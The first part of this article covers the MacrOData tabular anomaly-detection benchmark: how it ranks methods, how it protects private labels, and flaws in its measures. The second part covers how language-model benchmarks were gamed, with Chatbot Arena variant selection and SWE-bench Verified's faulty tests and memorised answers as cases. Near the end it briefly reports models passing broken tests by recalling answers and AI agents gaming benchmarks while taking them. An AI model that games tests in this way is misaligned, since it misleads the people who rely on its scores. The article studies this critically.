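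This works well for the 14 methods, because the search forces their averages to be accurate. A new method that behaves like one of them should also get a fair result. Researchers whose method works on a really new principle most need an accurate result, but for them the subset may be no better than any other 50 datasets. With the same variation of 0.08 as before, the standard error of such a method's average difference from an older method would be about 0.011, as on *ADBench*.

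One could test how serious this problem is by choosing the subset using 13 of the methods and checking how well it predicts the 14th method's average. Until someone does, the subsets are best used for trying out ideas and the full suite for the final comparison. A small public set that everyone uses during development also encourages the kind of tuning on test labels that Lu and Yan found in UB-GOLD.

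### Foundation models for tables

Three of the 14 methods are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained once on a huge number of tables and then applied to a new table without further training. One of them is FoMo-0D, which did about as well as KNN on *ADBench*. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger successor, OutFormer. Four of *MacrOData*'s five authors wrote that paper, so they have a stake in how OutFormer does.

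OutFormer has 45 million parameters and learned from about 1.5 million artificial tables. For each table, the network received up to 5,000 inliers as examples and had to classify other rows as inliers or anomalies. To score a new table, it works as follows:

1. Draw up to 1,000 of the training inliers at random, and up to 100 of the columns.
2. Give these to the network together with the test rows. The network returns an anomaly score for each test row in a single pass, with no fitting.
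3. Repeat this 50 times with different draws and average the scores.

The user has no hyperparameters to choose, which avoids the problem of tuning without labelled anomalies.

The artificial tables come from the same three kinds of generator as SynBench. Training on all three kinds at first lowered the average AUROC of a small version of the network on *ADBench* to 0.898, from 0.920 when it trained only on Gaussian mixtures. Ding, Wen and colleagues found that large errors on the other tables had kept the network from learning enough about the Gaussian ones. They therefore choose the training tables according to how much the errors vary within each kind of table. The network trains on more tables of a kind if it gets some rows right and others badly wrong, and on fewer if nearly all rows are easy or nearly all are far too hard. With this method, training on all three kinds reached 0.926.

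The third foundation model, TabPFN-OD, adapts a network that predicts one column of a table from the others. It predicts each column in turn, using the inliers as examples, and takes the average error as the anomaly score. The four-year-old patient who is 180 cm tall would score high, because the network will predict a much smaller height from the age.

### Fourteen methods compared

The table shows each method's mean rank by AUPRC. Ding and colleagues rank the 14 methods on each dataset from 1 (best) to 14, then average each method's ranks across datasets.

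| Method | Type | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | foundation model | 5.43 | 5.88 | 3.34 | 4.84 |
| EGMM | classical | 5.83 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | foundation model | 6.12 | 6.22 | 3.51 | 5.22 |
| DTE-NP | classical | 5.91 | 5.94 | 6.47 | 6.12 |
| LOF | classical | 6.86 | 6.97 | 4.92 | 6.20 |
| FoMo-0D | foundation model | 6.51 | 7.18 | 5.01 | 6.20 |
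| KNN | classical | 6.76 | 6.51 | 6.77 | 6.68 |
| DTE-C | deep | 7.64 | 7.26 | 5.58 | 6.78 |
| ICL | deep | 8.10 | 7.26 | 8.31 | 7.89 |
| One-class SVM | classical | 6.42 | 6.97 | 10.77 | 8.15 |
| CBLOF | classical | 7.98 | 7.83 | 9.37 | 8.42 |
| Isolation Forest | classical | 8.43 | 7.99 | 12.02 | 9.56 |
| GOAD | deep | 10.98 | 11.27 | 11.23 | 11.17 |
| NPT-AD | deep | 10.38 | 10.31 | 13.43 | 11.44 |

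Ding and colleagues say the combined results cover all 2,446 datasets, but the numbers match an average over the 2,246 public ones. DTE-C and ICL tie in mean rank on OvRBench by both AUROC and AUPRC, which looks like a mistake in the tables because the two networks are quite different.

OutFormer has the best combined rank, narrowly ahead of EGMM, a method from 2013. EGMM fits many Gaussian mixtures to random samples of the inliers, discards those that fit the remaining inliers badly, and gives a high score to points that are unlikely under the mixtures it keeps. It is much slower than OutFormer. No method dominates, since even OutFormer typically ranks about fifth or sixth on a real dataset.

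The four deep methods, which train a new neural network for each table, mostly do worse than the classical ones. The gap is smaller on wide tables. On OddBench datasets with more than 100 columns, the deep methods have an average rank of 8.7 and the classical ones 7.0, compared with 9.5 and 6.9 on narrower tables.

#### OutFormer's home advantage

SynBench makes up over a third of the combined average. OutFormer was trained on tables from the same generators, which is why *From Zero to Hero* calls SynBench "in-distribution". Training on the same kind of table can give a large advantage. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained only on copula tables with broken dependencies had an AUROC of 0.994 on new tables of that kind, compared with 0.849 for KNN.

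Within SynBench, the best method depends on the type of outlier. OutFormer has a mean rank of 1.3 on Gaussian mixtures and 6.8 on causal models with changed links. The corresponding mean ranks for TabPFN-OD are 8.4 and 3.1.

Without SynBench, OutFormer and EGMM are practically tied by AUPRC, with mean ranks of 5.67 and 5.69. By AUROC, the order on the real datasets is DTE-NP (5.65), EGMM (5.69) and OutFormer (5.90). Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between OutFormer and DTE-NP on OddBench (p = 0.58). *From Zero to Hero* likewise reports that OutFormer ties with DTE-NP, KNN and TabPFN-OD by AUROC on more than 1,500 real datasets, though it beats all three by AUPRC. So OutFormer is probably better at putting real anomalies at the very top of the list, but it has no clear lead when the whole list is evaluated.

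Ding and colleagues attribute the success of nearest-neighbour methods on *ADBench* to global outliers that resemble Gaussian noise, but DTE-NP also does well on OddBench. Either OddBench also has many such anomalies, or nearest-neighbour methods are good at finding several kinds.

#### Averaging over settings

Ding and colleagues evaluate each method without picking its best hyperparameters. They run the classical methods with every setting on a list and average the results. For each deep method, they run only five random settings out of 72 to 288, because running more would take too long. They run the foundation models with one fixed configuration.

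This avoids choosing settings with test labels, and it shows what a user who picks a setting blindly can expect. But the average depends on which settings are included. GOAD's list includes training for a single pass over the data, and a few poor options like that can worsen the result of a method whose recommended settings work well. This affects classical methods too. In a comparison on *ADBench* that Ding and colleagues cite, KNN's mean rank was 9.0 with the recommended five neighbours and 11.1 when averaged over several values. (The ranks are higher because that comparison had more methods.) By contrast, OutFormer's developers chose its configuration beforehand, using artificial validation data.

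A separate team, Choi, Lee and Yoo (2026), compared 31 methods on OddBench in *TaskBridge* and got a different order. They report 790 datasets, although only 690 have public labels. DTE-NP came second and KNN third by mean rank on both AUROC and AUPRC, while OutFormer came tenth on AUROC and sixth on AUPRC. This suggests that OutFormer's lead is fragile, but we can't say how much of the change is due to the settings, because the set of competing methods also differs and mean ranks depend on it.

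The team's own method, TaskBridge, ranked first. It turns a general foundation model into a detector by creating prediction tasks. For example, it divides one column into two or three ranges and has the model predict each row's range from the other columns. If the model gives a low probability to a row's actual range, the row's anomaly score rises. TaskBridge tries several such tasks on held-out inliers and artificially altered rows, and keeps the tasks that best separate the two groups. Choi and colleagues tuned the overall procedure using the labels of 46 *ADBench* datasets and then left it unchanged for OddBench, which is a legitimate way to use public labels. They report that the method performs worse when the supposedly normal data contains many anomalies.

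#### The supervised random forest

Ding and colleagues also compared OutFormer with a random forest that trains on labelled anomalies. The forest was consistently better on both OddBench and OvRBench. They take this as a sign of how much one-class methods, which learn from inliers alone, could still improve.

The comparison probably exaggerates the room for improvement. A dataset was kept only if a random forest reached an AUROC of at least 0.60 on it, which removed the tables on which random forests do badly. There was no such filter for OutFormer. The forest also learns from labeled anomalies, and a better model of normal data can't replace all of that information. For example, legitimate payments may give no indication that a certain ordinary-looking amount is typical of fraud.

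Users with even a few labelled anomalies should therefore use them. Foundation models also seem to be good at using such labels. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested four general tabular models with different amounts of labelled data. These models generally beat both a standard supervised classifier and methods designed for scarce labels, and their lead grew with the number of labelled anomalies.

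## MacrOData's private labels and leaderboard

Ding and colleagues kept the test labels of 200 datasets private to run a leaderboard. They drew 100 datasets at random from OddBench's 790 and 100 from OvRBench's 856. SynBench is entirely public.

For each private dataset, MacrOData releases the training inliers and the unlabelled test rows. It removes all metadata, including the link to the source, and shuffles the rows and columns. A researcher can't tell whether a table contains bank payments or readings from a pump, so the private datasets can't be used to test a detector that relies on column names.

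Participants can work out the number of anomalies in each test set from the fixed split, information that ordinary users don't have. The training set contains half of the inliers, and the test set contains the other half plus the anomalies, so a dataset with 4,750 training rows and 5,250 test rows must have 500 test anomalies. A team can use this number to set the threshold for F1, one of the leaderboard's metrics, by flagging the 500 highest-scoring rows. It doesn't help with AUROC or AUPRC, which depend only on the ranking.

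Because the private datasets were drawn at random, they should have much the same faults as the public ones. Deng found test anomalies identical to training inliers in a fifth of OddBench's public datasets, so we expect about 20 of its 100 private datasets to have them too, though only someone with the labels can find out which.

### Submitting to the leaderboard

Neither the paper nor the leaderboard page explains how a team submits its scores, how many attempts it gets, or what feedback it receives. MacrOData's front page on Hugging Face has no instructions either. In August 2026, the leaderboard, run by Ding and colleagues, listed 14 methods, all from their own paper.

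Outside teams have used the suite, but there is no clear sign that any has entered the leaderboard. Choi and colleagues report results for TaskBridge on 790 OddBench datasets, which would require the private labels, since only 690 of the datasets are public. Either the organisers scored the team's predictions on the other 100, or the team used only the public datasets but reported OddBench's full size.

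The form of the feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a team submits ten equally good versions of a detector, and chance makes each version's AUROC on a dataset vary with a standard deviation of 0.03:

- If the server returns only the average over the 200 datasets, chance moves that average by about 0.03/√200, or 0.002. The best of the ten versions gains about 0.003.
- If the server returns a score for each dataset, the team can pick the best version separately for each one. The expected gain is 1.54 × 0.03, or about 0.046.

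Separate scores would therefore let a team gain about 14 times as much from luck. VAND's 2026 rule, which requires teams to use one architecture and one set of hyperparameters for all products, would largely prevent this. Ding and colleagues promise to publish individual results for all 2,446 datasets, so they may be willing to release separate scores for the private ones too.

### How well anonymisation protects the labels

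Many of MacrOData's private labels were already on the web, because its tables come from GitHub, Common Crawl and established classification collections, whereas MVTec AD 2's private masks were new when MVTec withheld them. Ding and colleagues claim only that tracing the tables would be "prohibitively time-consuming". They don't report asking an outside team to try, and better tools may make the work faster.

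The risk is probably higher for the OvRBench datasets that come from collections many researchers already know. A random draw of 100 datasets should include about 23 of these.

Even a small leak of the private labels could change the order of the top methods. If a team had the labels for ten of the 200 private datasets and used them to come first instead of sixth on those ten, its average rank would improve by 10 × 5/200, or 0.25. On the public real datasets, the average AUROC ranks of the top three methods are also only 0.25 apart. The organisers could guard against this by asking for code and rerunning it, as VAND does.

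A large collection of web tables may include some of the private datasets and their labels, so a foundation model trained on it could also learn the answers without anyone intending it. OutFormer and FoMo-0D don't have this problem because they were trained only on artificial tables. But Real-TabPFN, which Ding and colleagues cite, was trained further on real tables. Removing names and shuffling rows may reduce the advantage a model gets from having trained on the private datasets, but we don't know by how much. The organisers could at least require entrants to disclose their training data.

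### Five measures of the same results

AUROCs from easy and hard datasets are difficult to average fairly, so the leaderboard compares methods with one another on each dataset. In the paper, Ding and colleagues define five measures, where E is a method's error, such as 1 − AUROC:

- Average rank is a method's mean position across the datasets, with 1 the best.
- Win rate is the share of contests a method wins. Each pair of methods has one contest per dataset, and a tie counts as half a win.
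- Elo is a rating system from chess. Every method starts at 1,000 and gains 32 × (result − expected result) after each contest. The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)), so a win between equals is worth 16 points.
- Rescaled AUROC, or rAUC, is 1 − (E − E_best)/(E_worst − E_best). The best method on a dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
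- Champion delta is 1 − E_best/E. The best method gets 0, and a method with twice the best method's error gets 0.5, or 50%.

The table shows five of the 14 methods on the leaderboard, compared by AUROC on the three parts of the suite combined.

| Method | Average rank | Win rate | Elo | rAUC | Champion delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMM | 4.76 | 0.69 | 1521 | 0.920 | 0.378 |
| OutFormer | 4.97 | 0.68 | 1342 | 0.931 | 0.364 |
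| TabPFN-OD | 5.21 | 0.65 | 1522 | 0.921 | 0.328 |
| DTE-NP | 5.72 | 0.62 | 1066 | 0.911 | 0.489 |
| NPT-AD | 11.56 | 0.18 | 138 | 0.724 | 0.683 |

EGMM leads on average rank and win rate, TabPFN-OD on Elo and champion delta, and OutFormer on rAUC. EGMM's two leads amount to one result, because with M methods the win rate is (M − average rank)/(M − 1), apart from how ties are handled.

Champion delta can magnify tiny differences on easy datasets. A method with an AUROC of 0.998 gets a champion delta of 0.5 if the best method has 0.999. A method with an AUROC of 0.6 gets the same champion delta if the best has 0.8, though that difference matters far more.

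#### Elo depends on the order of the datasets

Elo was designed for players whose strength changes, so recent contests count most. Suppose a method is rated 100 points above equally strong opponents. Each contest removes about 5% of that excess on average. With 13 opponents per dataset, one dataset removes nearly half of it, and ten remove almost all of it. The final rating therefore depends mostly on whichever datasets the program processes last.

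This seems to have happened on the leaderboard. The table shows Elo ratings based on AUROC for each part of the suite and for all three combined.

| Method | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 1262 | 1024 | 1347 | 1342 |
| TabPFN-OD | 1200 | 880 | 1522 | 1522 |
| KNN | 990 | 1274 | 1039 | 1037 |
| Isolation Forest | 865 | 1223 | 698 | 699 |
| One-class SVM | 1007 | 1125 | 397 | 397 |

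The combined ratings are almost the same as the SynBench ratings, differing by at most six points across all 14 methods. The program probably processed SynBench's artificial datasets last, which left the 1,446 real datasets with almost no influence. The order within SynBench may matter too. TabPFN-OD is rated 175 points above OutFormer, which implies that it would win about 73% of the time, yet their average ranks on SynBench are nearly equal, at 3.36 and 3.30. Ding and colleagues could fix this dependence on order by shuffling the datasets many times and averaging the ratings.

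#### Two definitions of the champion delta

Ding and colleagues use nearly the same symbol for two different measures, one in the paper and one on the leaderboard page. The leaderboard measure is a method's wins minus its losses, divided by its number of contests. Higher is better on this measure, whereas lower is better on the one in the paper.

The printed numbers follow the paper's definition, not the page's. The page's definition is equivalent to 2 × win rate − 1, which gives 0.14 for KNN and −0.62 for GOAD, one of the two weakest methods. The leaderboard shows 0.494 and 0.698. The formula does match the printed values for OutFormer (0.36) and EGMM (0.38), but only by coincidence. Anyone who read the leaderboard using the page's definition would conclude that GOAD is the best of the 14 methods.

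The page also redefines rAUC, as an average of win rates against longer and longer lists of competing methods. The printed numbers don't seem to fit either this definition or the paper's. NPT-AD's average AUROC rank on SynBench is 13.55 out of 14, so it must have come last on at least 55% of the datasets. The paper's formula gives it 0 on each of those, so its average can't exceed 0.45, but the paper's table lists 0.664. Its win rate of 0.03 also rules out 0.664 under the page's definition. The numbers look more like each method's AUROC divided by the best AUROC on the same dataset. If so, OutFormer's lead on this measure is only about one percentage point.

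### How a weak method can change the ranking

All five measures depend to some extent on which methods are compared. Suppose three detectors, A, B and C, have these AUROCs on five datasets, and a fourth detector, D, is added later.

| Detector | Datasets 1–3 | Datasets 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| D (added later) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

D has the lowest average AUROC of the four and is not the best on any dataset. But it beats A on the last two datasets, where A does badly. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show what happens to the other three.

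| Detector | Win rate without D | Win rate with D | rAUC without D | rAUC with D | Champion delta (either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Adding D puts B ahead of A, although no detector's scores change. A goes from winning six of its ten contests to nine of 15, while B goes from five of ten to ten of 15. A's average rank worsens from 1.8 to 2.2, and B's stays at 2.0. Champion delta doesn't change because D is never the best, but it would if a strong method were added.

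In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) compared 18 methods, including their own ZEN and FOCUS, on 47 *ADBench* datasets. One figure leaves out ZEN, and they warn that its average ranks differ from those in the main table. Their results also depend on the measure. With clean training data, FOCUS has the highest average AUROC (0.859, against 0.851 for KNN), but KNN has a better average rank than FOCUS (4.4 against 4.9).

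Comparing two methods directly avoids the problem because other methods don't affect the result. For each pair, Ding and colleagues add up the differences in score across all datasets. They then randomly flip the signs of the differences many times to see how often chance alone produces a sum as large. The test also takes into account how much a method wins by, which explains why OutFormer beats EGMM significantly by AUROC on the combined datasets although EGMM has the better average rank.

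Once outside teams can enter, each new method will shift the average ranks and win rates. A team in B's position would benefit from entering a few weak detectors like D. The organisers could prevent this by ranking every entry against the same reference methods, such as the original 14.

### The organisers' own entry

The people who run the leaderboard also built OutFormer, one of its top methods. Ding and colleagues introduced it together with OddBench and OvRBench in *From Zero to Hero*, and the MacrOData front page presents the suite and OutFormer side by side. Two of *MacrOData*'s authors, Wen and Akoglu, also worked on FoMo-0D, so the organisers helped develop two of the three foundation models on the leaderboard. *From Zero to Hero* declares no competing financial interests, but researchers also gain recognition when their method ranks first on a benchmark that others use.

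The organisers have two advantages over other entrants. They hold the private labels, so they can score as many versions of OutFormer as they like. They also choose the benchmark's datasets, methods and measures. There is no evidence that they misused the labels, and they tuned OutFormer's training schedule on artificial data. They also report unflattering results, such as OutFormer's tie with DTE-NP by AUROC on real datasets. But on the combined public datasets, which include SynBench, OutFormer significantly beats every other method by AUROC.

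MacrOData's main safeguard is openness. Its developers have promised to release the code that selects and builds the datasets, each method's result on every dataset, and the trained OutFormer network. Anyone can then run their own public comparison, as TaskBridge's developers did. Open code also helps outsiders find mistakes. For example, Bershtman and Cohen discovered that *ADBench*'s official code copies rows in its 12 smallest datasets before splitting them, so most test rows in those datasets have a copy in the training data.

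Openness doesn't help with the private part of the benchmark, because only the organisers can check the scores. An outside group could hold the labels and score every entry, including OutFormer, under the same submission limit. The organisers could then no longer test their own methods freely, and other teams would have less reason to doubt the ranking. But the organisers built the datasets and have already seen the labels, so a completely fair test of their future methods would require the outside group to add datasets the organisers haven't seen.

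### Comparing public and private scores

Because of the random draw, comparing scores on the public and private datasets can test for overfitting. A detector not tuned on the public labels should do equally well on both, apart from chance. If a team has used those labels to choose settings or checkpoints, its score should be lower on the private datasets.

A method's lead over a fixed reference, such as KNN with k = 5, is the best measure to compare, because the private datasets may be slightly harder than the public ones. If a new method beats KNN by 0.030 on the public datasets but by only 0.005 on the private ones, most of its apparent advantage probably comes from tuning.

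We can estimate how small an effect this test could detect. Assume, as before, that the difference between two methods varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.08. With 1,446 public real datasets and 200 private ones, the standard error of the change in lead is

0.08 × √(1/1446 + 1/200) ≈ 0.006

The drop of 0.025 in the example is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence. An inflation of 0.05, like the one Lu and Yan measured when UB-GOLD's code used test labels to choose checkpoints, would be unmistakable, but an effect of 0.01 or less could easily go unnoticed. Adding private datasets would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding public ones, because the 200 private datasets cause most of it.

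The test can't detect every problem. If a model saw web tables during training, its scores on both parts could rise equally, since both come from the same sources. Repeated submissions to the leaderboard could also raise the private scores.

Ding and colleagues haven't published any scores for the private part alone. Subtracting the public results from the combined ones wouldn't recover them, because the combined tables almost certainly cover only the public datasets. Isolation Forest has average AUROC ranks of 7.43, 7.30 and 11.42 on the public datasets of the three parts. The average of these, weighted by the number of datasets, is 8.81, exactly the combined figure in the paper. For that figure to include the private datasets, Isolation Forest would need an average rank of about 8.8 on them, compared with 7.4 on the public real datasets, a difference of about five standard errors.

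The organisers could publish the private averages of the 14 existing methods now. They didn't use the public labels to pick these methods' settings, so the public and private scores should agree closely if the two parts are equally hard. Publishing the averages would check this and give later entries a baseline. Fourteen averages over 200 datasets would reveal very little about the hidden labels.

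## Language-model benchmarks: gamed rankings and measured saturation

MacrOData's leaderboard has apparently had no outside competition yet, but language-model benchmarks have had plenty. AI companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, and customers use the scores to decide what to buy. Serious problems emerged with two of the best-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. Chatbot Arena let companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one. SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests, and models had learned some of its answers during training.

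### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now simply Arena. It has no answer key. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that it beats model j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The published scores are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Unlike the Elo ratings on MacrOData's leaderboard, they don't depend on the order of the contests, because Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once.

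The labels are about as private as labels can be, since they don't exist until a visitor votes, but companies still found ways to gain an advantage. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under code names, and could then publish the best score and drop the others. They counted 27 such variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

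Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

#### The best of 27 variants

We can estimate how much a company gains from luck alone by publishing the best of 27 equally good variants. If a model wins about half of its n votes, the log-odds of winning have a standard error of 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is worth about 174 points, so the score has a standard error of about 347/√n. The best of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean:

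- With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 11 points and the gain is about 22.
- With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 6 points and the gain is about 13.

Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

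Real variants also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the votes reflect what users want in general. But a company that picks the variant with the most votes may get the one that best pleases Arena's visitors, who ask a lot of puzzles and programming questions.

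The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

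A gain of 50 points would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27, more than twice the sampling error with 1,000 votes. Most of the gain would then come from real differences between variants, which LMArena doesn't count as bias. The pair that differed by 38 points shows that differences this large can occur, but one pair is weak evidence of how common they are.

#### Llama 4

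Meta tested 27 private variants before making an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick public in second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, but that the score differences between models were often marginal. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

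The two versions were different models, so luck can't explain the fall of 30 places. Baidu had broken ImageNet's submission limit ten years earlier, but Arena had no fixed limit on how many private variants Meta could test.

#### Questions as training data

Companies also receive many of the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data, Google's 19.2%, 83 open-weight models together 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and put the share for open models at 40.9%. LMArena's figure includes open-weight models, so it hardly conflicts with Singh and colleagues' estimates, which give open-weight and fully open-source models a combined 38.6%.

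To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so the model had learned little from the Arena data that was useful elsewhere.

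LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. But Arena's new questions resemble its old ones. About 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A company that knows last month's questions therefore has an advantage, even though nobody has cast this month's votes yet.

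Which models Arena keeps can also affect the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped including 205 of the 243 models in contests without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47. They also simulated four models answering two kinds of question. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When most of the questions changed from the first kind to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, because D's old losses to B still counted and D had no chance to win on the new questions.

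#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The two most important were to publish the score of every variant, with no way to retract it, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per company. Arena has adopted neither, but it has changed other rules:

- The rules that LMArena (2025) issued on 27 May label a score "provisional" if the company tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label stays until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models.
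- In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that had been through anonymous testing, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.
- If a company wants a score before its model's public release, it must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that Arena will remove the model if the two differ.

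Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Votes cast after release reduce the gain from luck. Suppose a variant has a 22-point lead due to luck after 1,000 votes, then receives 2,000 more after its release. About 7 points of that lead remain if Arena averages all the votes, and none if it counts only the new ones. The rules don't specify which method Arena uses.

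Fresh votes work much like the private part of a Kaggle test set, which gives no feedback until the competition is over. But they can't correct for a company choosing the variant that Arena's visitors like best, because the new votes come from the same kind of visitor.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model doesn't see, one to check that the fix works and the other to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

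Some of the original tasks were impossible because their descriptions left out something the tests required. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as a "human-validated subset" (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The subset became a standard part of model announcements.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks.

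#### Faulty tests

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.
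- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults that programmers had repaired together.
- The other seven had various other flaws.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Much of the remaining difference between models would then depend on how well they guessed what the faulty tests required.

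The first review had three engineers per task and still missed these flaws. Benchmark builders who check anomaly datasets by hand, as Ding and colleagues did for OddBench, will probably miss some too.

#### Answers in the training data

A model trained on the original repair can use it to meet the tests' requirements. OpenAI began to suspect this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task didn't describe and correctly linked it to a later version of the software.

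The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole rise in the best score over the previous six months. Memorised details could therefore account for a gain of that size. This doesn't prove that memorisation produced the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized any of the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or repairs. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of the description and the exact change to the code. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected for each model, so we can't calculate how much the scores were inflated.

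Private labels would have offered little protection, because the fixes were on GitHub before anyone turned them into a benchmark. Many of MacrOData's private labels have the same weakness.

#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, after OpenAI's own checks found fewer traces of memorised answers there. It later audited the public tasks, called almost 30% of them broken, and withdrew the recommendation five months after making it, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

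*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones by guessing, by remembering the answers or because the tests were too lenient.

Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't check the verdicts, or exclude the faulty tasks and recompute the scores. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail covering the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. An organiser with private labels could publish most of this without revealing any answers.

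AI agents can also game a benchmark while taking it. Wilson (2026) discusses several recent cases in *What I learned from cheating clankers*.

### An index of saturation

Both of these benchmarks attracted attention because something specific went wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looks for a general pattern in 60 text benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the maximum. It uses the term stagnation when the best models are indistinguishable but their scores are still far from the maximum.

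They measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. It uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test items n:

1. Replace n with a smaller "effective" sample size, √n.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores as √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].
3. Divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by this standard error to get R.
4. The index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is much larger.

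Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

For a benchmark with 1,000 items, a top score of 0.92 and a fifth-best score of 0.88, the terms s(1 − s) are 0.0736 and 0.1056, and their sum is 0.1792.

- With the effective sample size of √1000, or 31.6, the standard error is √(0.1792/31.6) = 0.075. R is 0.04/0.075 = 0.53, and the index is exp(−0.28), or about 0.75.
- With the full 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.1792/1000) = 0.013. R is 2.99, and the index is exp(−8.9), or about 0.0001.

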